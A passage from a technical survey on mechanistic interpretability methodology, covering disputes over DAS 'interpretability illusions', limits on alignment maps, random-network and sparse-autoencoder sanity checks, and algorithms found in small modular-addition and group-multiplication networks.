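This also bears on ROME, which edits facts by making a small change to an MLP layer's output weights. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues could closely approximate ROME's edits by intervening on one direction. When they removed the part of that direction that has no effect on the layer's output, the edits almost completely failed. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the layer stored the fact. This may explain why Hase and colleagues had found in 2023 that ROME works even in layers where the fact is supposedly absent.

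### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". They argued that activations naturally vary along directions that later components ignore, so a genuine representation can include a part that has no effect on the output, and finding such a part does not show that the representation is illusory. Geiger is also an author of the 2024 conference version of the paper they criticised.

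Their example is a toy network from the original paper. It turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, so the output equals x. Makelov and colleagues treat the third value as the one that really carries the signal. Patching it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 gives an output of 5, as it should. But when Wu and colleagues removed the ineffective part of the third value's direction, they got only 1.8, so the correct direction seemed to fail the test.

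That result depends on scaling. Wu and colleagues left the remaining part of the direction shorter than length 1, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it before patching. With rescaling, the output is 5 and the genuine direction passes. The illusory direction, a diagonal between the first two values, also gives 5, because removing the ineffective part reduces both directions to the same line. The test therefore doesn't distinguish them in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' conclusion but not their calculation. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the coordinates swaps the two directions' roles.

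Wu and colleagues also objected to measuring the reduction in logit difference, which can look large when little has changed. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves. They regard 4% interchange accuracy as a failure to find anything, and cite scores of around 85% from their own work on another model.

The model in the IOI experiment was much more confident than that, with an average logit difference of about 3.3. Removing 46.7% of this difference would cut the odds in favour of the right name from about 27:1 to about 6:1. Makelov and colleagues add that four heads write the position signal and three read it, so even a genuine contributor might not change the answer on its own.

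For factual recall, Wu and colleagues objected that each direction had been trained on a single pair of facts and never tested on others. Such a direction might only implement the rule "give the source's answer". The objection is sound for the learned directions but weaker against the finding about ROME, which edits individual facts by design.

The two sides agree on most of the IOI evidence. When Wu and colleagues reran the search, they got 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer, and they too concluded that the MLP layer carries hardly any position information. The two sides still disagree about how to interpret an effect like the one in the two-dimensional example, where patching one diagonal, (1, 1)/√2, raises b by 1 and patching the other, (1, −1)/√2, lowers it by 1. One interpretation is that the layer contributes nothing, and another is that it contains two mechanisms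 that cancel out.

Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as an interesting discovery of hidden causal structure. Makelov and colleagues admit they have no definition of the true explanation, but consider widespread, almost exact cancellation unlikely. Their position is stronger for claims about what the model normally does, since b never changes in normal operation. There is no illusion if the claim is only about what the model would do under intervention.

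### Maps with no limits

In DAS, a rotation converts activations into the coordinates that the experimenter swaps. Causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation, and any invertible function, or alignment map, will do. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on this map, researchers can match a network perfectly to any algorithm for its task, under five conditions:

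- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, the map can act as a lookup table. Each activation identifies its input, so the map can store the algorithm's answer for every possible swap and return an activation that makes the network output that answer. The algorithm's steps then occur in the map, whether or not they occur in the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) raises a different problem, that one network can have several valid explanations.

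The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that it can be learned from data. To test whether it can, Sutter and colleagues trained small networks to report whether the items matched in both of two pairs or in neither. With rotations, accuracy for the natural algorithm dropped in the third layer, which would suggest that the intermediate results were no longer available there. With a flexible non-linear map, the drop disappeared, and accuracy exceeded 80% even on an untrained network, on a task with only two possible answers.

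They also studied the IOI task in Pythia, a family of language models, using an algorithm that checks the order of the names. The non-linear map reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size they tried. On the 410-million-parameter model it was almost perfect throughout training, even though the model didn't begin to learn the task until around step 3,000. Rotations came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model.

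Accuracy stayed near 50% with every type of map for one algorithm, which copies the first item and does everything else in the final step. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their non-linear map, so the experiments don't show that every match is achievable in practice.

Networks seem to store some information non-linearly, so restricting the search to rotations could miss real variables. But allowing any map makes success meaningless. Sutter and colleagues offer no general rule for which maps to allow.

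### Rotations are not a complete safeguard

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed that even linear maps can join unrelated directions. In the two-dimensional example, suppose a represents the gender of a sentence's subject and b determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. Patching the diagonal would make gender appear to control the verb. Unlike in the original illusion, the model may use both directions, but for separate purposes.

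A suitable linear map provably exists if one direction cleanly separates the inputs, another reliably steers the output, and the inputs in each group are close enough together along the separating direction. Rotations can have the same problem under stricter conditions.

In a Pythia model, a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates could make the subject's gender control the verb, so that "The woman next to the counter" favoured "are". No linguist would propose this rule, so the example is harmless, but the same structure also appeared in a case that could mislead someone.

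When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one, and researchers had suggested that language models might also have a "carry" variable. If so, replacing its value with the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier searches using rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B. A slightly more flexible map succeeded, but further tests suggested that it had combined a direction that distinguishes the problems with another that adds or subtracts ten.

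Sutter, Yao and colleagues consider a feature unfaithful if it combines directions that the model processes independently, which moves the dispute away from ineffective directions. They concede that independence is hard to define in a network, and offer only conditions that they think are usually sufficient.

### Which checks help

Tests on held-out inputs can expose a map that has memorised its training data, provided the inputs are different enough. In the Pythia experiments, accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from training. But such tests cannot detect a shortcut that works for every input. Makelov and colleagues tested their MLP direction on new names, objects, places and a new sentence template, and it still had its effect.

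Using simple maps makes a search less able to produce structure that isn't in the model, and such a search can fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for a carry variable in two versions of a model. After patching, one version gave the right answer for only 1 of 64 held-out pairs, and the other for 8 of 64. Because such failures are possible, a success with a simple map is informative, and trying the same map on an untrained network gives some idea of how informative.

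*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) looks for the inputs on which an algorithm fails to match the model. It tests swaps between every pair of sampled inputs, in both directions, and groups the inputs for which the swaps work. Researchers can then limit their claim about the algorithm to those inputs instead of applying it to the whole task.

Comparing a part's effect with that of the full component reveals effects that cancel out in normal operation. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) proved in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect, as with the two diagonals.

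DAS usually trains a direction to make the desired answer as likely as possible, which favours such parts. In one small model judging a movie review, intervening on a learned direction in the last state before the output had three times the effect of replacing the entire input. Most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models when Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input. By this standard, the effect of even the successful residual-stream direction in the IOI experiment is inflated, because intervening on it reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the full residual stream.

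This comparison works best when the two prompts differ only in the variable of interest. Otherwise, copying the whole state also replaces things that should stay the same. Another option is to choose subspaces without training on the effect. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) chooses subspaces that are as independent of each other as possible before patching them.

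The most direct check is whether the model uses the direction in normal operation. For the IOI task, Makelov and colleagues calculated which direction in the residual stream most affects the name movers' choice between the two names. Its cosine similarity with the direction found by DAS was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They also showed that the S-inhibition heads write to the DAS direction. These results link the DAS direction to components before and after it in the circuit.

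Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved activations around the two-dimensional plane their map had found and recorded the outputs. For genuine subject-verb agreement, activations from ordinary singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the carry variable, the two kinds of problem separated along one diagonal, but the output changed along the other.

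Ablating the plane lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while ablating random planes left it at 99.12% on average. This suggests that the model hardly depends on the supposed carry variable, although self-repair could be hiding some of its contribution.

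## Controls with random networks and retrained feature dictionaries

In 2009 the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. They then tested thousands of small cubes of its brain, called voxels, one by one, and found some that seemed to respond. With so many tests, some voxels will seem to respond by chance, just as one of 144 irrelevant attention heads may show a sensible-looking pattern. Bennett's team had left out the correction for the number of tests, as other researchers often did at the time.

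*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that interpretability needs similar checks. A null control repeats an analysis where it should find no real mechanism, such as on a network with random weights. Julius Adebayo and colleagues ran an early version in 2018, when they randomised the weights of image classifiers and found that some saliency maps barely changed. Leavitt and Morcos later criticised this insensitivity.

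### Explanations as estimates

Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Like a poll result, it comes from a limited sample and could have come out differently, so it needs a margin of error and a comparison with stated alternatives. To test one, a researcher scores it on the trained network, repeats the whole analysis on B randomised networks, and calculates

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

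If 3 of 100 randomised networks match the trained one, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 randomised networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 runs can be enough to reach the usual 5% threshold.

One study applied the random-network control to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only those on BERT's middle layers did better than probes on the randomised copies.

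The other layers can still contain the information, because much of it is already in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before the first layer, and survives a pass through random layers. In Pythia-160M, a linear probe on the embeddings of place names explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly. Anyone who compared the trained layers only with guessing would credit them with geographic information that was mostly already in the embeddings.

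### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this kind of control on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five variants of each:

- the trained model
- the model as it was before training
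- the model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
- the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each token, so that the same word looked different every time

They expected the last variant to yield nothing interpretable. For each SAE, they sampled 100 features and had a language model describe each one from passages that activated it. They then gave the language model passages with some tokens marked and had it predict from the description whether the marked tokens activate the feature.

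In the largest model, the description scores for the trained and randomised variants overlapped, while those for the variant with random vectors stayed near chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of trained and randomised networks about equally well in many settings. The gap in description scores between trained and randomised networks was wider in small models, which fits an earlier finding by Anthropic researchers that such scores could be used to distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

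Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated the trained models from the randomised ones. They used entropy to calculate how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of zero, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of three bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the randomised ones, because most of their features responded to only one or a few tokens.

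High entropy alone is weak evidence, since the variant with random vectors had it too. That variant's features fired on many tokens with no pattern that a description could capture. Only the trained model had features that fired on many different tokens and whose descriptions still predicted when they would fire.

The language model's descriptions can obscure the difference. The strongest examples for one feature in a randomised network were all of the token "Stark", taken from Starkville, a lighting company called Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. But the language model described the feature as "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something".

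An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title identifies the metrics as the problem, and the current text states that SAEs may still capture more from trained networks than from random ones. Méloux and colleagues cite the result as an example of a "dead salmon" artifact. That description is fair when someone offers a high average score as evidence of learned computation, but the result doesn't show that any particular feature of a trained model is spurious.

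### Why random networks have structure

A network with random weights still processes real text. The word "papers" enters it as the same vector each time, and the layers, though random, are fixed, so they treat that vector consistently. Suppose an activation x is a sum of a few feature directions out of many. This can be written x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z is a list of mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

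Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but z is the same and just as sparse, so an SAE may be able to recover it.

Real layers also contain nonlinear steps. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found that random two-layer networks could preserve this sparse structure and perhaps add to it. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers. Either way, an SAE trained on a random network may be describing something real about the text, but it would be wrong to credit the network with having learned it.

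How much structure remains in a random network depends on the data. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs recovered meaningful features much better from trained transformers than from random ones. A rare word usually has a specific meaning, so sparse structure in text tends to match concepts. But a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not correspond to any rare item in the list of moves.

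### Randomising the dictionary

The random part can also be in the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed one or the other at random values and trained the rest on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a Google model. In a milder version, "soft-frozen", the decoder directions could move, but only while their cosine similarity to their starting points stayed at 0.8 or more. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

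The soft-frozen SAEs scored close to ordinary ones. Their descriptions averaged 0.88, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and in another SAE design they explained 79% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85%. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good results on these metrics aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

However, soft-frozen directions are far from random, because training could still turn each one a good way towards a real feature. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to some perpendicular direction that training favours. Two unrelated directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

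Fully frozen SAEs are a cleaner control, and most of their results were clearly worse than those of ordinary SAEs. With a frozen decoder, explained variance fell to 58%. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had descriptions that scored above 0.7. The exception was a test that picks the single feature that best predicts a concept, such as the language of a text. At one sparsity setting, frozen and ordinary decoders both scored 0.70, where chance is 0.50. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will fit a concept by luck.

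Korznikov and colleagues give stronger evidence against relying on reconstruction. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth, called TopK because it keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, recovered 43%.

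### Retraining with another seed or size

If an SAE finds the units that a model computes with, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a similarity of at least 0.7 to those of the same partner.

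By this rule, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on a layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared features were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865, but the feature matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A high-scoring description is therefore weak evidence that a feature would appear again if the SAE were retrained.

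Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, instead varied the size of the SAE, training SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features on one layer of GPT-2 small. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (43%) had no close match in the smallest, although *Position* gives the share missing from smaller SAEs as about a third. One of the missing features responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding all the missing features to the smaller SAE cut its reconstruction error by almost 10%, so they carried information it lacked.

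Small dictionaries leave out some concepts, as expected, but large ones combine concepts, which is more awkward. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination of colour and shape, so that only one is active at a time. Training favours this because it penalises active features.

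Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training another SAE on the decoder directions of a large one. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. The parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the breakdowns are approximate. Even so, a language model given descriptions of the parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

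Leask and colleagues also found that 94% of features had a match between two SAEs of the same size, which seems to contradict Paulo and Belrose. The likely reason is that Leask and colleagues used an older design that penalises the total activity of the features, whereas Paulo and Belrose's main results come from TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose also tried the older design and found it more stable.

### Stable and unstable features

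Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues measured the stability of individual features in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 TopK SAEs on a GPT-2 layer, with 16,384 features each, and looked for a close match to each feature in the other 95. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. The share of these unstable features levelled off at around 8% with longer training.

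The unstable features mattered less. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as of stable features to allow for how rarely they fire. Descriptions of unstable features more often mentioned fragments of words, while descriptions of stable features more often mentioned phrases.

An unstable feature can still reflect something real. If a model stores information in a plane, one SAE may represent it with two directions and another with the same two rotated by 45 degrees. The plane then recurs even though no single direction does so reliably. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in one plane. The 80 recurred almost every time, and the 20 only about a quarter of the time.

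In GPT-2, the unstable features from different runs occupied much the same subspace. But that subspace has an effective size of roughly 450 to 500 dimensions, out of the layer's 768, so knowing the subspace does little to identify the features in it. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this mechanism may not explain every unstable feature.

They also repeated the experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2. The share of stable features collapsed, but description scores could still be high, so stability distinguished the two networks where descriptions might not have. The collapse is a little puzzling if features in random networks mostly track single tokens, because the tokens are the same in every run. One possible reason is that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so an SAE with 16,384 features can't have one for each, and different runs may produce features for different tokens or groups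 of tokens.

### Matching the control to the claim

| Claim | Control | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training produced this representation | Randomise all the weights | Random networks score as well |
| The layers compute it and don't just pass it on | Keep the trained embeddings and randomise the layers | The score barely changes |
| The SAE learned its directions from the activations | Fix the directions at random values | The frozen SAE scores as well |
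| A feature is more than an accident of one training run | Retrain the SAE with other seeds and sizes | The feature rarely recurs |

A network can also be randomised in several ways. Heap and colleagues found that networks re-randomised to match the trained weights' mean and variance resembled the trained model more than the network before training did. They suspect this is because training changes the overall size of the weights. The re-randomised network is therefore the harder test, and if a claim passes only against the untrained network, the result may be partly due to weight size.

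Random networks are less useful as a control for claims about behaviour. An untrained GPT-2 can't do the IOI task, so a circuit's failure to reproduce the task there is uninformative. Random sets of components in the trained model are a better comparison. Random networks are still worth trying when the method itself could produce the behaviour, as with the flexible alignment maps that reached perfect accuracy on untrained models.

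None of these controls can distinguish between two explanations that both fit the trained network, such as two circuits that each contain a different one of two redundant routes. Méloux and colleagues show that intervening on the intact system can reveal both routes. In their example, two components each copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. When the input is 0, setting either component to 1 changes the output to 1, which a circuit without that component can't predict.

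## Small networks whose algorithm can be checked

A small network trained to add two whole numbers below 113 has only 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can test them all. They can also read every weight and compare the network's answers with an exact definition of the task. Claims about how GPT-2 works, by contrast, rest on samples, because nobody can list every text it might receive. Small arithmetic networks therefore offer the strictest conditions available for testing a mechanistic claim, but researchers have still disagreed about what these networks do.

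### Addition on a clock

Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number, the modulus, as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 12, 8 + 6 = 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add with a modulus of 113, using 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. The network memorised the answers for these pairs early in training, but took around 10,000 passes through them to learn to add the remaining pairs. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

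Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network turns numbers into angles. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Together they make 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. The network represents a number a by the cosine and sine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It then combines two numbers according to the standard identities

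cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

and gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. In the clock example, 2 scores 1, 3 scores 0.87 and 8 scores −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle, the closest wrong answers score 0.998, barely less than 1. To separate them more clearly from the right answer, the network adds the scores from five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 for k = 14, but only about 1.4 out of 5 in total if all five count equally.

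This formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits across all combinations of inputs and answers. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with the formula's scores, the loss also fell, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The lower loss is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula always favours the right answer and would give a low loss whatever the network did.

The evidence from inside the network is stronger. Nanda and colleagues found ten directions in the MLP layer's activations that closely matched the cosine and sine of w(a + b) for each of five values of k. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, and removing them made the network do worse than guessing.

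They did not explain how the MLP layer produces these values from its inputs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that this left the layer as a black box, even though people regarded the network as fully understood.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks with a modulus of 59 and found that some used a different algorithm. They named the algorithm described above the "clock". It has to multiply values from the two numbers, which attention makes easier. When they fixed the attention weights to be equal for both numbers, the network averaged the two points on the circle instead.

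On the 12-hour clock, 8 and 6 add up to 2, and their midpoint lies inside the circle in the direction of 210°. 9 and 5 also add up to 2, and their midpoint lies in the same direction but closer to the centre. The midpoint for 1 and 1 is in the opposite direction, at 30°. All pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints on one line through the centre, and each other total has its own line. The region around each line looks like two opposite slices of pizza, so the network can find the total by working out which slices the midpoint is in.

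This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre, where all the slices meet. The score for an answer c reflects this weakness:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is zero when a and b are opposite each other. The score for the right answer should therefore depend on the distance between a and b in a pizza network, but not in a clock network. The table compares two networks that both add perfectly.

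| Measure | Fixed attention (pizza) | Ordinary attention (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance (near 0 if distance determines the right answer's score, near 1 if it has no effect) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetry (how similarly the output responds to small changes in each number's representation) | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Accuracy when the network can use only its three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

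Zhong and colleagues also varied the attention gradually between the two settings and found a sharp transition from one algorithm to the other. Only 34% of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the team left for later study. So even on a task with only 3,481 inputs, a network can get every answer right in a way that no one has described.

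Later studies have made the distinction between clock and pizza less clear. Yip and colleagues found that the clock formula fits the overall logits of a pizza network better than the pizza formula does, explaining 98% of the variance compared with 86%. This is because most neurons also respond weakly to a second circle, on which every angle is doubled. Numbers opposite each other on the main circle coincide on the second one, so it helps where the pizza algorithm is weakest. Zhong and colleagues had noticed these extra circles but thought they contributed little.

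In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues go further and argue that both kinds of network use the same algorithm. They downloaded one of the original clock networks and found that the inputs to its MLP neurons formed a flat disc, as they do in a pizza network, with two dimensions capturing over 99% of the variation. Across 703 trained networks of four designs, the neurons in clock and pizza networks were tuned in almost the same way. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. Some of the same researchers had already proposed a single account of both kinds of network in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

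The two sets of measurements are compatible because they concern different stages. Zhong and colleagues measured the outputs, where the two networks in the table clearly differ, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues mainly measured the first layer of neurons, where they barely differ. Whether these are two algorithms or two versions of one depends on how much detail the word "algorithm" covers. The formula for the final scores holds either way, but the claim that clock networks multiply before the MLP layer fits poorly with the disc.

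### The group-multiplication dispute

Another dispute concerned a harder kind of arithmetic, combining elements of a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, subject to a few conditions. One example is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and the order matters, unlike in addition.

The network receives two rearrangements and must output the result of combining them. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) still uses this task, training the network on 40% of the 14,400 pairs and testing it on the other 8,640. The test pairs combine rearrangements in new ways, so the network can succeed on them only by learning the rule.

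*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) bases its explanation on group representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. Every finite group has a limited number of basic representations. In this account, the network looks up the matrices for the inputs a and b, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. The clock algorithm is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

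They had several kinds of evidence:

- In their main network, two basic representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, although 120 logits could in principle vary in 120 independent ways.
- The network's lookup tables for a and b contained almost nothing except these two representations.
- Removing the product matrix for the larger representation from the neurons' activations raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the separate matrices for a and b had no effect.
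- Networks trained on six other groups gave similar results.

They didn't show how the neurons multiply matrices. Each neuron only adds up its inputs and outputs zero if the total is negative. In the larger of the two sets of neurons, the product accounted for 11.3% of the variance in activity, while the separate matrices for a and b accounted for 77%.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. They wrote that Chughtai and colleagues' paper "alleges to find a different algorithm for this same problem". They explained the network using subgroups, which are smaller groups inside the full one, and cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides the group. For example, one coset contains the 24 rearrangements that put object 1 in position 3.

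According to Stander and colleagues, each neuron checks whether the result belongs to a particular block. If it does, the neuron's two inputs cancel and the neuron does not fire. If not, the neuron can fire and make answers outside the block more likely. They supported this with causal interventions on the network. But many sets of weights would fit this description, including some that would make the network fail. They also left out the bias, a constant that the network adds to each answer's score.

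### How the two accounts fit together

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both accounts described individual neurons correctly but did not fully explain how the neurons work together.

Suppose the network has to apply rearrangement y and then rearrangement x, and one of its neurons deals with object 1 and position 3. Rearrangement y moves object 1 to some position, and x fills position 3 from some position. If these two positions are the same, object 1 ends up in position 3. The network has a number for each of the five positions, and the neuron subtracts the number for one of these two positions from the number for the other. The neuron fires only if the difference is positive, and it then lowers the score of every answer that puts object 1 in position 3.

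A complete set has 25 neurons, one for each object and position. Each neuron misses about half of the mismatches because it can't respond to a negative difference. But every wrong answer misplaces at least two objects, and the five objects' differences add up to zero, so at least one difference must be positive. The right answer is therefore the only one that no active neuron counts against.

This explains what both earlier teams saw. Each of the neuron's inputs depends only on where one object goes or where one position is filled from, so it has the same value for every rearrangement in a coset. The inputs also belong to a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. Wu and colleagues proved that an input has both properties exactly when it has the form their account requires. They added an account of how each neuron's inputs relate to its output and how the neurons combine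 into complete sets.

Their account also explained why networks learned one four-dimensional representation of S₅ much more often than another of the same size, which had surprised Chughtai and colleagues. A complete set of neurons for the common representation has 25 members, while a set for the rarer one has at least 100.

Stander and colleagues' interventions could not have settled the dispute. When Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which the coset account could not be true, the results pointed in the same direction as before. The two conclusions are better understood as partial descriptions of the same neurons, each mistaken for the whole algorithm, although Lan and colleagues, who cite the dispute in proposing a new reviewing system, describe them as contradictory.

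### Compact proofs

To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues used a method that Jason Gross and colleagues introduced in 2024. If researchers understand a network, they should be able to guarantee a minimum accuracy without trying every input. The researchers write a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns a minimum accuracy that holds even if the explanation is wrong. Such a guarantee is called a compact proof if the program needs less computation than trying every input.

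Without an explanation, the program can either get an exact answer by running the network on every input, which is slow, or return 0%, a guarantee that is always true but useless. A better explanation should let the program guarantee a higher percentage, run faster, or both. Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers that have no MLP layers and pick the largest of several numbers.

For the group networks, the program works as follows:

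1. It builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates the margin by which the ideal network prefers the right answer to the best wrong one.
3. It calculates a limit on how much the real network's margin could fall short of the ideal one.
4. It counts the input pairs for which the ideal margin is larger than this limit.

If the ideal margin on a pair is 5 and the real margin can fall short of it by at most 3, the real network must get that pair right. If the shortfall could be as large as 6, the pair doesn't count towards the guarantee, even if the network gets it right. According to Wu and colleagues, the ideal network's symmetry gives it the same margin on all 14,400 pairs, so the second step needs only one run.

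Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. Trying every input took 2.20 seconds per network on average, while their proof took 0.75 seconds. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks. The average guarantee was 50.4%, but the guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the rest. The proof based on the coset account gave 0% for every network, and they could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either.

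When they inspected the networks with poor guarantees, they found that many did not fit their account. In some, for example, the set of neurons was incomplete. All 100 networks had the properties described in the two earlier papers, so checking for those properties would not have revealed the difference. This is a good argument for the method, because its developers used it to find networks they had not understood.

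A low guarantee is more ambiguous than a high one, because a poorly constructed proof can give a low guarantee even when the explanation behind it is good. Wu and colleagues wrote both the 

coset proof and the proof for their own account, and they acknowledge that some of their assumptions in the coset proof may be too pessimistic. Their results are strong evidence for their own account in about half the networks, but the coset proof's 0% guarantee would be weak evidence against the coset account on its own.

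### From one layer to many

Yip and colleagues used the same approach to explain the MLP layer in pizza networks and found that the layer approximates the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes a narrow rectangle, and the total area gives the score that the pizza algorithm needs. In their main network, the approximation was off by only 3–5%, depending on the frequency, but the proof guaranteed only that the error was at most 48–70%. This bound is at least ten times larger than the actual error because the proof assumes that the rectangles' errors never cancel out, although in practice many do.

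MLP layers are also the main obstacle to compact proofs for larger networks. Layers that only multiply and add can be merged into one, so a deep network made of them is no harder to describe than a shallow one. The nonlinear step in each MLP layer prevents this merging. Errors also compound, because a loose bound on one layer becomes even looser after the next.

Wu and colleagues' proof saves more computation as the task grows. For a network of a given width, doubling the number of group elements multiplies the computation needed to try every input by eight, but the computation needed for the proof by only four. Language tasks, however, usually have no exact definition of the right answer, so it is unclear what a proof of accuracy would guarantee.

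### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

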